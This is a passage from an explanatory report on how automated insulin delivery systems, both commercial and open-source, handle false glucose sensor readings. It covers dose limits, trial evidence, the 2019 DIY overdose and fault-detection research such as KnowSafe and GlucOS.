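There is little evidence on how often this happens, as the review of alarms in children showed. Over-trust is even harder to measure, but the training probably encourages it. ADCES tells Omnipod, Tandem and twiist users that it is generally best not to override the suggested bolus, and says of the iLet that "a hands-off approach is necessary." This advice is sensible because users who add insulin on their own may forget what the controller has already given. But users who spend months learning not to interfere must still recognize the rare occasion when they should.

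### What the Omnipod 5 pivotal trial can show

Insulet's pivotal trial, the main study it used to show regulators that the Omnipod 5 is safe and effective, enrolled 240 people with type 1 diabetes, 112 of them children aged 6 to 13. They followed their usual treatment for two weeks and then used the Omnipod 5 with a Dexcom G6 sensor for three months. Time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in the children, a gain of roughly four hours a day, and from 64.7% to 73.9% in the adolescents and adults, a gain of roughly two hours. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking part in a study.

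The controller did particularly well at night, with time in range reaching 78.1% in both age groups between midnight and 6 a.m. Patients are least able to catch a false reading while asleep, but they also have no meals to miscount, so these figures measure how well the system works with mostly good data.

Participants had three episodes of severe hypoglycemia, in which they needed another person's help, and one case of ketoacidosis from a suspected infusion-site failure. In the FDA summary, the rate of severe hypoglycemia is 0.004 events per person-month, or about five per 100 people per year, but with only three events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to 15. Insulet attributes none of the three to automated dosing or a malfunction. Prolonged high glucose with raised ketones was more common, with 18 episodes, 13 of them in children.

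The participants spent about 95% of the time in automated mode. Insulet's guide treats the Limited state as part of automated mode, so the 95% may include hours in which the Pod had no glucose readings.

The trial provides little evidence about how the controller handles input failures, because it did not deliberately cause any. Its 240 participants used the system for three months each, or 60 years in total. Even if no false reading caused a severe low in that time, the true rate could be as high as one per 20 years of use, by the usual statistical rule for events that never occur in a sample. That would mean 5,000 severe lows a year among 100,000 users. The participants wore about 2,200 Dexcom G6 sensors, which last 10 days each, so a fault affecting one sensor in 1,000 would have occurred about twice, too rarely to show how the controller copes with it.

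The participants were also better prepared than many patients. Insulet excluded anyone with severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis in the previous six months. Nearly all participants had used a CGM before, and about nine in ten had used a pump. They were therefore more likely than beginners to spot a bad reading, but the published results do not include how often they had to do so.

Simulated patients are the obvious way to test these failures, because feeding false readings to a controller that is dosing a real person would be hard to justify. Insulet used a simulated trial to support the December 2025 clearance, but the study the FDA describes compared a new glucose target of 100 mg/dL with the existing target of 110 mg/dL and did not test bad sensor data.

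## How do open-source systems limit the damage from a bad reading?

Developers of open-source systems expected bad readings from the start, and they limit the harm mainly by capping how much insulin the program can add. One cap in OpenAPS would leave the person with the faulty sensor in the opening worked example near 110 mg/dL instead of 60. But users choose most of these caps, and newer versions of the software deliver insulin faster and need looser caps to work well.

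### The original OpenAPS design

Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand built the first OpenAPS system in December 2014 from an older insulin pump, according to AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas*. The program ran on a small computer outside the pump, and that computer could lose power or radio contact. OpenAPS therefore requires each command to be safe even if no other follows it. The program sets a temporary basal rate, usually for 30 minutes, chosen so that glucose should stay in range if the temporary rate runs out and the programmed basal rate resumes. If the computer fails, the pump returns to the programmed rate on its own when the temporary rate ends.

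OpenAPS avoids relying on any single reading, without necessarily rejecting odd ones. A brief error does little harm because the program recalculates every five minutes, and it also discounts sudden jumps. tmecklem's *Determine Basal*, a user's copy of the dosing code from August 2017, takes the smaller of the latest change in glucose and an average of recent changes. If three readings of 150 mg/dL come before one of 210, the latest change is 60 but the average over 15 minutes is 20 per reading, so the program uses 20.

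If the data conflict, such as when the program forecasts a low but glucose is rising, it cancels any temporary rate and returns to the programmed basal rate until new readings resolve the conflict. It does the same if it lacks information it needs.

Some sensors report a fault by sending a very low number in place of a glucose value. The 2017 code treated anything below 39 mg/dL as a fault and returned a high basal rate to normal. But a reading of 30 could also be real, in which case the person needs the pump to stop. In a GitHub discussion that the developer sulkaharo started, Leibrand said he thought Dexcom used only numbers up to about 12 as error codes, and suggested lowering the cutoff to about 20. The unofficial *Clinical Safety Audit Report* (2025) found that the code now checks for values of 10 or below and for exactly 38.

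The OpenAPS design is weaker against a sensor stuck on a low value. If glucose is more than 30 mg/dL below the target range, OpenAPS sets the basal rate to zero for 30 minutes and keeps renewing that command until glucose starts rising. The reference design specifies no time limit. At a basal rate of 1.1 U an hour and a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, eight hours without insulin would eventually raise glucose by about 350 mg/dL. Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose feature stops after two hours for this reason.

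The original algorithm, oref0, cannot give boluses. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often a program may request one, so a bug that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount. If a faulty program sent a 1 U bolus every five minutes for an hour, the person would receive 12 U, enough to lower glucose by 480 mg/dL at a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit. Temporary basal commands don't add up this way because each new one replaces the last. If the program sent "2.1 U an hour for 30 minutes" every five minutes for an hour, the pump would run at that rate for 85 minutes and deliver about 1.4 U more than the usual basal insulin.

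### The faulty sensor again, with limits

OpenAPS has two limits on extra insulin. One is a ceiling on the temporary basal rate, which is the lowest of three values:

- the maximum rate set on the pump
- 3 times the highest basal rate in the person's daily schedule
- 4 times the current basal rate

The dosing program limits the basal rate to the lowest of three values, which are the pump's maximum, three times the person's highest basal rate and four times their current basal rate. In a sample configuration from the project's documentation, the pump maximum is 3 U an hour, the highest basal rate is 1.3 and the current basal rate is 1.1. The three values are then 3, 3.9 and 4.4, so the ceiling is 3 U an hour. If the same person's basal rate fell to 0.4 U an hour in the early morning, the ceiling would fall to 1.6. The pump also enforces its own maximum, so it ignores any command above that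 rate even if the dosing program has a bug.

The ceiling is meant to limit extra insulin to a rate the user can offset by eating sugar. In this configuration the extra insulin is at most 1.9 U an hour, which someone who needs 1 U for every 10 g of carbohydrate could offset by eating 19 g an hour. OpenAPS concludes that the user can completely prevent harm by eating, but this is true only if the user is awake and knows that something is wrong.

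The second limit caps insulin on board. In the 2017 code it covers only insulin that the program itself has added through basal changes, and the sample configuration sets it at 1 U. In the opening example, true glucose was 150 mg/dL, the sensor read 210, the target was 120 and the person had 0.5 U on board. The unprotected formula calculated a further dose of 1.75 U. If the 0.5 U came from earlier basal adjustments, the program can add only 0.5 U more. It spreads this over 30 minutes by raising the basal rate from 1.1 to 2.1 U an hour, which is below the ceiling. Each 0.5 U lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, so true glucose ends at 150 − 20 − 20 = 110 mg/dL.

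| Limit on insulin on board | Source of the 0.5 U already on board | Extra insulin allowed | Where true glucose ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (formula alone) | either | 1.75 U | 60 |
| 1 U | the user's bolus | 1 U | 90 |
| 1 U | basal adjustments | 0.5 U | 110 |
| 0 U (the default) | basal adjustments | none | 130 |

A rising trend in the false readings could make the program request more than 1.75 U, but the limit on insulin on board would cut the request to that amount. The rate ceiling alone would not have prevented the low, because it slows delivery without capping the total. At 1.9 U an hour above basal, the pump would need about 55 minutes to deliver 1.75 U, which leaves time for a better reading to arrive.

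Even that bound weakens if the error lasts all night, because the program may replace insulin as it wears off. If the sensor sticks at 210 mg/dL and each unit of insulin acts evenly over four hours, keeping 1 U on board takes 0.5 U of extra insulin an hour, which lowers true glucose by 20 mg/dL an hour. Someone who started at 150 mg/dL would reach 70 after about four hours. The formula alone would keep 2.25 U on board, and the same drop would take less than two hours.

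One OpenAPS feature slightly worsens the effect of a stuck sensor. The program compares the actual change in glucose with the change that insulin should have caused, and projects the difference forward for 30 minutes. If insulin should have lowered glucose by 2 mg/dL in the last five minutes and the reading has not moved, the program adds 12 mg/dL to its forecast and calculates that another 0.3 U is needed. This helps when glucose is actually high and not falling. When the sensor is stuck, the program still responds to the missing fall with more insulin, and only the limits restrain it.

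The same limits also hold back insulin that a person needs. If the reading of 210 were correct, the limit of 1 U would leave this person at about 170 mg/dL instead of 120 until some of the insulin wore off or the user gave a bolus. With the default limit of zero, OpenAPS does almost nothing but prevent lows, and it adds insulin only to replace basal insulin that it has recently withheld.

### What changed when the program could give boluses

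Temporary basal rates act slowly after a meal, so the developers extended the algorithm to give very small automatic boluses, which they call supermicroboluses. This version, oref1, brought back the danger that oref0 had ruled out by prohibiting automatic boluses, so the developers replaced the prohibition with a series of checks.

Before a microbolus, the program must confirm that it has accounted for all the insulin the pump has delivered. It notes how much insulin is in the reservoir, reads the pump's history and calculates the dose. Immediately before delivery, it checks the reservoir again and confirms that no other bolus is in progress. If the reservoir level has dropped since the first check, someone or something else has given insulin. The pump's clock must also be within 60 seconds of the computer's, according to OpenAPS's *oref1 (super advanced features)*.

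The program then gives only part of the dose it calculates. The reference design sets the share at one third, partly because some users run two computers that might dose at the same moment, which would deliver two thirds of the calculated dose. The project's oref1 instructions give the share as half, and the 2025 review found half in the code. At that setting, two computers dosing together would deliver the full calculated dose, leaving no margin.

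A microbolus also can't exceed 30 minutes of basal insulin or the remaining allowance of insulin on board. In the faulty-sensor example with the 1 U limit, the program may add 0.5 U. The 2017 code would give a third of that as a microbolus, rounded to 0.2 U, while oref0 would deliver less than 0.1 U of extra insulin in the first five minutes. The final total is the same, but with microboluses more of it is in the body by the time a corrected reading arrives.

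Another oref1 safeguard is to stop basal insulin for a long period. Before a microbolus, the program calculates how long the pump would have to stay off to bring glucose back to target if the meal stopped being absorbed. It then sets a zero rate for that time, up to two hours in the 2017 code. At 1.1 U an hour, two hours without basal insulin offsets 2.2 U, or 88 mg/dL, even if the computer loses contact with the pump. This protects well against a miscounted meal but not against a falsely high reading, because the calculation starts from that reading. With the sensor at 210, the forecast without any carbohydrate is still 190, well above target, so the program doesn't turn the basal insulin off.

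The limit on insulin on board has also changed, and it can now give less protection against false readings. The 2017 code counted only the program's own basal adjustments toward this limit. The developers later removed most of the distinction between basal and bolus insulin, and the oref1 instructions warn that a meal bolus can use up the whole allowance. Someone who takes 6 U for dinner and wants the program to be able to add 1 U needs a limit of 7 U. That limit still applies late at night, when the dinner insulin is gone. It would then allow the entire 1.75 U in the example, and true glucose would end at 60, as it does with no limit.

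OpenAPS asks users to run oref0 for more than two weeks before they turn on microboluses, and to check their settings with a separate tuning program. In the reference design, microboluses work only while the body is still absorbing carbohydrate, so the system normally returns to oref0 while the user sleeps. Later options let users keep microboluses on all the time, which led to a dispute about noisy sensors.

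### Noisy and jumping readings

In October 2017, Leibrand warned on GitHub (scottleibrand, 2017) that a long run of falsely high readings could cause serious hypoglycemia in people who kept microboluses on at all hours. He was concerned about unofficial apps and readers that pass a commercial sensor's signal to the dosing program. Dexcom's official software shows question marks instead of a number when the signal is very noisy. A user of one unofficial app, xDrip+, had reported false readings above 300 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes.

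The app had detected the noise, but a developer found that it labeled every reading it uploaded as clean, so the dosing program could not identify the noisy ones. The app's developer changed this within a day or so, and sulkaharo proposed that OpenAPS treat a very noisy reading as a sensor fault. Leibrand still merged the warning into the code that November because many people were using older versions of the app. The 2025 review reports that the code now blocks microboluses when the noise level is 3 or higher.

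One participant in the discussion had used microboluses around the clock for a couple of weeks. Pressure on the sensor often caused false lows, and when the readings recovered, the program gave microboluses of 0.1 U, no more than a high basal rate would have delivered. This experience was reassuring about false lows, but it provided little evidence about the more serious fault, a long run of false highs, which the participant had never seen.

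OpenAPS also blocks microboluses when glucose appears to change by more than 20% from one reading to the next. If the reading jumps from 150 to 210 mg/dL, the change of 60 is more than 20% of 210, which is 42, so the program withholds the microbolus. If the next reading is also 210, microboluses can resume. The check therefore protects against a single false spike but not against a sensor that jumps and stays wrong, or one that drifts.

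Real glucose can also rise this fast. Foxy7 (2020) proposed letting users change the threshold because fast-acting carbohydrate regularly triggered the block when glucose was fairly low. In one log, glucose was about 106 mg/dL and the largest change was about 25, just over the 21 allowed. The program blocked the microbolus but still raised the basal rate from 0.35 to 1.6 U an hour. The block slows the delivery of extra insulin but doesn't stop it altogether, so a false alarm does little harm.

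### AndroidAPS and Loop

AndroidAPS runs the OpenAPS algorithms on an Android phone and adds limits that users can't change in the settings. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* gives the maximum basal rate as 2 U an hour for a child, 5 for a teenager, 10 for an adult, 12 for an adult with insulin resistance and 25 in pregnancy. These limits mainly catch typing errors. At 10 U an hour, an adult with a basal rate of 1.1 would receive about 4.5 U extra in half an hour, enough to lower glucose by 180 mg/dL, so protection against a bad reading still depends mostly on the lower maximum the user sets.

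AndroidAPS also turned Leibrand's warning into a restriction. If a sensor does not transmit a noise level, the app disables the options that allow microboluses at all times or for hours after a meal, according to AndroidAPS's *Smoothing blood glucose data*. If the readings are visibly wrong, the documentation tells users to turn off automated dosing until they have fixed the problem. Users must also work through a series of training objectives, and can't use microboluses until the ninth.

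Both AndroidAPS and OpenAPS can adjust a person's correction factor when recent readings suggest a change in sensitivity to insulin. Bad readings could mislead this adjustment for hours, so the programs divide the normal correction factor by a ratio that stays between 0.7 and 1.2 by default. With these limits, a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit cannot fall below about 33.

Loop, which runs on an iPhone, has the same kind of fallback as OpenAPS. If it lacks any of the data it needs for a forecast, the current temporary rate runs out after at most 30 minutes and the pump returns to its scheduled basal rate, according to *Basal Adjustments*, a copy of the community's documentation. If Loop forecasts that glucose will end above target but dip below it on the way, it gives only the scheduled basal rate. This protects against giving insulin too early, but like the oref1 safeguards, it depends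 on a forecast that starts from the latest reading.

Unlike most commercial controllers, all three systems have code that anyone can read to see what the program will do with a given reading. This is how the noise problem became publicly known. Users can also remove any limit by changing the code.

### The 2019 overdose

On May 17, 2019, the FDA warned people with diabetes against using devices it had not authorized, after receiving a report of an insulin overdose that needed medical treatment. The patient had an FDA-authorized sensor, but an unauthorized device used its own algorithm to convert the sensor's signal to glucose values. An unauthorized automated dosing system then gave too much insulin in response to repeated false highs (Healthcare Purchasing News, *FDA Safety Communication*, 2019). The patient survived, an FDA spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (*A diabetes patient hurt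 by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning*, 2019).

The FDA could not determine whether the converting device had calculated the wrong glucose values or the dosing system had misread the signal it received, according to the safety communication quoted in Health Data Management's *FDA issues warning about use of diabetes management devices*. The FDA did not name the dosing program or publish its settings. With a 1 U limit on insulin on board, false highs would have lowered glucose by roughly 20 mg/dL an hour, so the program's limits were probably looser, or the fault lasted many hours, or the software failed to enforce its limits.

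The developers of OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS replied in a joint statement, reported by AJMC, that the incident had happened outside the United States and the patient had recovered. They asked users to report such events. Leibrand had warned 19 months earlier that an unofficial reader could pass long runs of falsely high readings to a dosing program.

The FDA described the glucose monitoring part of the system as "illegally marketed", meaning a company was selling it without authorization. Its warning therefore covered both commercial products and patients who combine parts themselves. AJMC reported that the FDA had until then left the open-source developers alone because they gave their software away. The agency acknowledged that people built these systems out of preference or because of cost, but worried that they did not fully understand the risks.

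JDRF, the largest American charity for type 1 diabetes research, took a middle position. In *JDRF Statement on FDA Safety Warning for DIY Systems*, its president, Kowalski, called the warning "not unexpected" and encouraged people to report problems, but said each person should weigh the risks and benefits themselves. MedTech Dive noted that authorized systems also had faults. In October 2018, Medtronic had warned that its MiniMed 670G pump could lose its audible alerts.

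One reported overdose among thousands of users is weak evidence of how safe these systems are. A company that sells a pump must collect complaints and report serious injuries to the FDA, but nobody has to do this for software that volunteers publish. The developers were therefore right to ask for reports, though voluntary reports are likely to miss many events. The case is better evidence of where the danger lies, because the fault arose between the sensor and the controller, in a step that neither the sensor's manufacturer nor the FDA had tested.

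### What the trials found, and Tidepool Loop

In 2022, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues published better evidence in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, a randomized trial in New Zealand. They assigned 97 children and adults either to AndroidAPS, running the OpenAPS algorithm, or to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. After 24 weeks, time in range was 71.2% with AndroidAPS and 54.5% without it. Adjusted for differences at the start, the gain was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis.

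The trial is good evidence that the algorithm works but much weaker evidence about rare harm, because only 44 people used AndroidAPS, for about 20 years of use in total. They had no severe lows in that time, but the true rate could still be as high as one per seven years of use. The participants wore Dexcom G6 sensors, which calculate glucose with the manufacturer's algorithm, so the trial did not test unofficial readers like the one in the 2019 case. Lewis, a co-author, is a founder of OpenAPS.

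The study of Loop was larger but had a weaker design. Lum and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System*, followed 558 people who had chosen to start using it. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. Their rate of severe hypoglycemia was about 19 events per 100 people per year, compared with a self-reported rate of 181 in the three months before. There was no control group, and people often try a new treatment after a bad period, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. The Omnipod 5 trial had a lower rate, about five, but it excluded anyone with recent severe hypoglycemia.

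This study supported an application by Tidepool, a nonprofit that set out to make Loop an authorized product. After a review of about two years, the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. It was the first controller with open-source origins to be cleared. Under the rules for controllers, Tidepool Loop has to take its readings from authorized sensors and authenticate the devices it connects to. Those rules address the untested link in the 2019 case more directly than any dose limit could.

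Patients could not use Tidepool Loop until a company made a compatible pump, the twiist, which reached the US market in 2025. The volunteer-built versions of Loop, AndroidAPS and OpenAPS remain available without FDA authorization.

### The dispute over access to pumps

The weakness that led to Medtronic's 2019 recall let outside software control some older pumps, which made the first open-source systems possible. People who had built a system around one of these pumps lost that treatment if they exchanged the pump for a secure model.

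OpenAPS developers want manufacturers to publish a way for other software to read and control their devices, and say they will keep reverse engineering pumps until that happens. Cost and insurance add to the pressure. AJMC reported that the insurer UnitedHealthcare began moving adult members to Medtronic's pumps in 2016, which left some people without the system they would have chosen. In 2017, JDRF began a program to encourage open protocols so that patients could get FDA-reviewed versions of the do-it-yourself systems.

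Manufacturers have reason to be cautious, because if an unknown program makes a pump deliver too much insulin, the injured patient may well sue the company that made the pump. The FDA objects that untested combinations create risks nobody has evaluated, as in the 2019 overdose.

Security and access conflict less than they seem to. Authentication lets a pump recognize the controllers on an approved list, and a pump could let its owner add a controller through a deliberate pairing step while still rejecting a stranger's commands. The disagreement is about who should control that list. Since 2019 the FDA has had a category for pumps that work with other companies' controllers, but it expects those controllers to be authorized too, and it does not require a manufacturer to accept any particular one.

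Tidepool's route satisfies both concerns, but it is slow. Review took about two years, patients waited two more for a pump they could use with it, and each new algorithm would need its own review. The volunteer projects can fix a problem in days, as the developer of xDrip+ did with the noise labels, but their users have to notice the fix and install it. They also depend on a shrinking supply of old pumps or on newer ones that the developers have learned to control without the manufacturer's help.

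## Can software tell a false reading from a true one?

Software can catch many false readings, such as sudden jumps, frozen values and readings that don't fit the insulin already delivered. But with only one glucose sensor, it cannot tell a normal meal from a series of false readings that resembles one. Researchers have tested the best detectors mostly on simulated patients, so the detectors' error rates in daily life are still unknown. GlucOS, a research system, limits the dose without judging whether the reading is true.

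### Three families of detection

The simplest detectors check the range and rate of change of the readings, as OpenAPS does when it withholds a microbolus after a 20% jump. Niu and Lam's review of 76 papers on attacks and defenses describes other rules, including ones that flag a run of identical values or recognize false lows caused by pressure on the sensor. Such rules need little computing power, which suits a small wearable device, but they only catch faults that somebody has thought of. Adding a new rule to a device already on sale can also require another round of regulatory approval.

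Other detectors use a model of the person's body to predict the next reading from past glucose, insulin and meals. A large difference between the prediction and the reading suggests a fault. If the model predicts 148 mg/dL, a reading of 151 is within ordinary error, but 210 suggests a fault. A drifting sensor is harder to catch because each reading is only slightly off. A program can detect drift by keeping a running total of the differences, minus an allowance for ordinary error in each reading. If every reading is 4 mg/dL above its prediction and the allowance is 2, the total grows by 2 each time. It reaches an alarm threshold of 20 after 10 readings, or 50 minutes, when the sensor is about 40 mg/dL out.

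Glucose forecasts depend on accurate meal records. In one study that Niu and Lam summarize, Facchinetti and colleagues (2013) fitted a model to each person's overnight data, when people rarely eat, and missed fewer than 5% of sensor failures. When Del Favero and colleagues (2014) extended the method to the whole day, it missed 15%. Both results come mainly from 100 simulated patients.

A classifier learns from data labeled "normal" or "faulty" and then sorts new data into the two groups. It doesn't need a model of the body, but it needs labeled faults, which are rare and hard to collect from real patients. Most researchers therefore simulate them. Astillo and colleagues (2022) reached 99% accuracy this way, but a high score on simulated faults is weak evidence that a classifier will detect faults the simulator leaves out.

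Software can get around the shortage by learning only what normal data look like and flagging anything unusual. Meneghetti and colleagues (2022) tried this on recorded clinical data with 20 failures of the infusion site, where the pump's tube enters the skin. Their method caught 15, with about one false alarm every 12 days.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms.

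When faults are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a dangerous sensor fault happens on one night in 1,000. A detector catches 99% of these faults and raises a false alarm on only 1% of normal nights. Over 100,000 nights, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nights with a fault | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 normal nights | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. If instead the fault were ten times rarer and the false-alarm rate were unchanged, only 1% would be real.

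Published false-alarm rates are also easy to misread, because some count readings and others count nights or days. A CGM that reports every five minutes produces 144 readings in a 12-hour night. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of readings at random, about three normal nights in four would include at least one false alarm. False alarms tend to come in clusters, so fewer nights are affected, but the rate per night is still much higher than the rate per reading.

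Data from people show the same problem with a more common fault. In another study covered by the review, Howsmon and colleagues (2018) monitored 19 people for two weeks and detected 22 of 25 infusion-site failures, with 0.22 false alarms per person per day. That is about 59 false alarms over 266 person-days, so roughly one alarm in four was real, even though a failure occurred about every 11 person-days.

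The value of such a detector depends on what the device does after an alarm. In the example above, each person would have about four alarms a year. If an alarm only prompts a fingerstick, that is a small burden for catching nearly every fault. But if each alarm stops insulin for six hours, the detector would interrupt treatment needlessly on 999 nights to protect people on 99. At a basal rate of 1 U an hour and a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, each interruption would eventually raise glucose by 240 mg/dL.

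### Monitors tested on simulated patients

Some monitors check the insulin command instead of the glucose reading. The monitor in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) is a small program between the controller and the pump. It uses glucose, insulin on board and how fast each is changing to apply 12 rules about which commands are unsafe. For example, if glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board is above a threshold, the controller must not increase insulin. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the program learned the thresholds for each patient from simulated faults.

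The tests of the monitor used 20 simulated patients, ten in each of two simulators, Glucosym and UVA/Padova. Each patient had 882 runs, and each run covered about 12 hours overnight, with no meals or exercise and one temporary fault inside the controller. Without a monitor, 34% of the runs on Glucosym and 39% of those on UVA/Padova led to dangerously high or low glucose. On Glucosym, where the controller was OpenAPS, glucose reached dangerous levels about three hours after the fault on average, which would leave time to intervene.

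The table compares this monitor with four others. The percentages refer to five-minute steps, not whole nights.

| Monitor | Glucosym: missed | Glucosym: false alarms | UVA/Padova: missed | UVA/Padova: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate rules from medical guidelines | 32% | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Glucose forecast | 33% | 2% | under 1% | 1% |
| Decision tree (a simple classifier) | under 1% | 8% | under 1% | 20% |
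| Neural network trained on 30-minute sequences | 1% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Context-aware rules | under 1% | 1% or less | 2% | under 1% |

The range and rate rules did badly on both simulators, but in opposite ways. They flag glucose outside 70 to 180 mg/dL and changes of more than a few mg/dL between readings. UVA/Padova adds sensor noise to its readings, which probably explains why the rules raised an alarm at almost every step there. A fixed rule can therefore seem cautious or useless depending on the data.

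The context-aware monitor had the best overall score on both simulators. But when Zhou and colleagues counted whole runs, it raised a false alarm in 10% to 12% of the runs that never became dangerous. The decision tree raised one in 56% of the safe runs on Glucosym and in nearly all of those on UVA/Padova.

The researchers then let the monitors replace unsafe commands. The context-aware monitor prevented 54% of the dangerous runs and caused eight new ones. The decision tree gave the longest warning, but it prevented only 40% and caused 227 new ones, because it often changed the dose when nothing was wrong. On data without faults, a score that combines misses and false alarms dropped by at least 49% for the neural network and the other classifiers, and by 4% for the context-aware monitor.

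These results depend on fitting the monitor to each patient. In the three simulated patients with individually reported results, the monitor missed 2% or less with personal thresholds and 21% to 28% with thresholds learned from other patients. The monitor would need several days of a real patient's data to work well, and perhaps refitting when the patient's insulin needs changed.

The more serious limitation is that the monitor relies on accurate sensor readings. The simulated faults corrupted values inside the controller, while the monitor still received correct readings. If the sensor read 60 mg/dL too high, the monitor would check the dose against the same wrong number the controller used and would probably allow it.

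*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach with neural networks that forecast glucose up to two hours ahead. If the forecast leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, KnowSafe plans a path back into range and replaces the controller's commands with ones that follow it. The tests again used 20 simulated patients on nights without meals. KnowSafe brought glucose back to target in 92.8% of 6,545 dangerous runs, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a version without built-in medical rules. Glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL.

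KnowSafe also raised false alarms in 5.4% of the runs that were safe without it, though its corrections caused no new danger. If a dangerous fault happened on one night in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false at that rate, even if it caught every fault. The safety of the corrections matters more than the false alarm rate, because a false alarm does little harm when it leads to a safe correction.

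Unlike the 2021 study, this one included a test with compromised sensors. Zhou and colleagues added a detector that keeps a running total of forecast errors, as described above. With a sensitive enough threshold, it caught every simulated attack. KnowSafe then ignored the suspect readings and estimated glucose from earlier trusted data. Its success rate fell only from 92.8% to 88.7%, but glucose went below 70 mg/dL in 3.5% of the runs instead of 0.7%. These results are encouraging, but the tests covered nights without meals, which are the easiest setting for this kind of detector because few things can make the forecast wrong.

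The researchers also used recordings from people, but these contained too few dangerous events to test anything except the glucose forecasts. The average forecast error was 6.4 mg/dL on data from a trial with 45 participants and 7.7 mg/dL on data donated by users of open-source systems. In the simulators it ranged from 0.4 to 7.2 mg/dL, depending on the simulator and on how far ahead the program forecast.

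Glucose also seems easier to control in simulated patients than in real ones. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) describes the simulators and controllers used in KnowSafe's tests. Given the insulin doses from a six-month trial with 168 people, the simulators reproduced the recorded glucose well. But the OpenAPS algorithm kept simulated patients in the safe range 93.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for people using the same algorithm in the New Zealand trial of AndroidAPS. Real lives include forgotten meals, exercise and illness, which also make detection difficult.

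### GlucOS: limiting the dose without judging the data

Neural networks can anticipate meals and give insulin earlier, but nobody can fully check how they reach a dose. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) therefore designed *GlucOS* to let people use any dosing algorithm, even a malicious one, without the risk of a large overdose.

Some methods rely on the idea that all correct dosing algorithms give about the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, because the food a person eats largely determines how much they need. Algorithms differ mainly in timing. A good prediction can therefore justify giving insulin early, but not giving much more of it in total.

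GlucOS runs two algorithms. The untrusted one, usually a neural network, predicts meals and sets insulin doses ahead of them. The trusted one is a simple proportional-integral-derivative controller that responds only to measured glucose and recorded insulin. Each calculates a basal rate every five minutes. GlucOS then adds up how far the untrusted algorithm has deviated from the trusted one over the past three hours. If the total is within a limit, the pump follows the untrusted algorithm. Otherwise, GlucOS reduces the dose to the limit.

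The limit is three hours' worth of basal insulin. For a person who gets 1 U an hour, the untrusted algorithm can deliver up to 3 U more than the trusted algorithm would. If it set a rate of 10 U an hour while the trusted algorithm set 1 U, the excess would grow by about 0.75 U every five minutes and reach the limit in 20 minutes. If the predicted meal never came, the pump could withhold basal insulin while the liver's normal glucose production offset the surplus over the next three hours.

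This limit makes an overdose smaller but does not rule out hypoglycemia. With a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, 3 U lowers glucose by 120 mg/dL, and much of that fall can happen before withholding basal insulin offsets it. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could lead to low glucose. A tighter limit would be safer but would further restrict the early meal doses that make the neural network useful.

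They tested the limit on 21 simulated patients. For the attack, they multiplied every dose from the neural network by ten.

| Dosing | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Neural network, no limit | 88.4% |
| Neural network with the limit | 86.8% |
| Trusted algorithm alone | 82.5% |
| Tenfold doses, no limit | 0% |
| Tenfold doses with the limit | 78.2% |

Without the limit, every simulated patient was hypoglycemic the entire time, which the researchers say would probably have been fatal. With it, patients' glucose was in range 78.2% of the time on average, and the limit reduced time in range by less than two percentage points when the neural network was uncompromised. The averages do not show how much of the remaining 22% was low glucose, so they do not show whether the system met the researchers' goal of keeping hypoglycemia below 4% of the time.

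The trusted part has to be correct, so the researchers kept it small and used formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification. They count 1,192 lines and 63 inputs and settings in the main dosing function of OpenAPS, compared with 25 lines in their own version. The proofs exposed nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the handling of user settings. The proofs cover a version of the code written in a special language. The researchers translated that version into the app by hand, so translation errors are still possible.

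GlucOS also checks the messages that leave the software controlling the pump. To test this, the researchers attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the software so that it added, dropped and changed commands. GlucOS detected every change. If the software drops a command to cancel a dose, GlucOS sends the cancellation itself.

There is little evidence from people. One person has used the full system to deliver insulin since November 2023. Niu and Lam list this as a six-month trial, but Venugopalan and colleagues report performance over 11 months. In the first week of using only the neural network, the person's time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% in the preceding weeks on the trusted algorithm. One week of data from someone whose control was already excellent cannot show that the system is safe or that the neural network is better.

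Another six people, all students with type 1 diabetes, used only the alerts. The software fits a line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the user if the line reaches hypoglycemia within 15 minutes. Over two months, average time in hypoglycemia fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, though there was no control group. Five of the six changed the alert settings, which the researchers had first planned to keep the same for everyone.

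GlucOS has one check that comes close to detecting faults. It stops insulin if glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than the recorded insulin can explain. If this lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and hands over control. Over 90 days, the check was active 9% of the time for the one full user, with 49 episodes of half an hour or more. None lasted long enough to end automation. The researchers reviewed one week with the user and found that exercise had caused all five of its long episodes. The check responded properly to a real change in the body, but it would have had a very high false-alarm rate as a fault detector.

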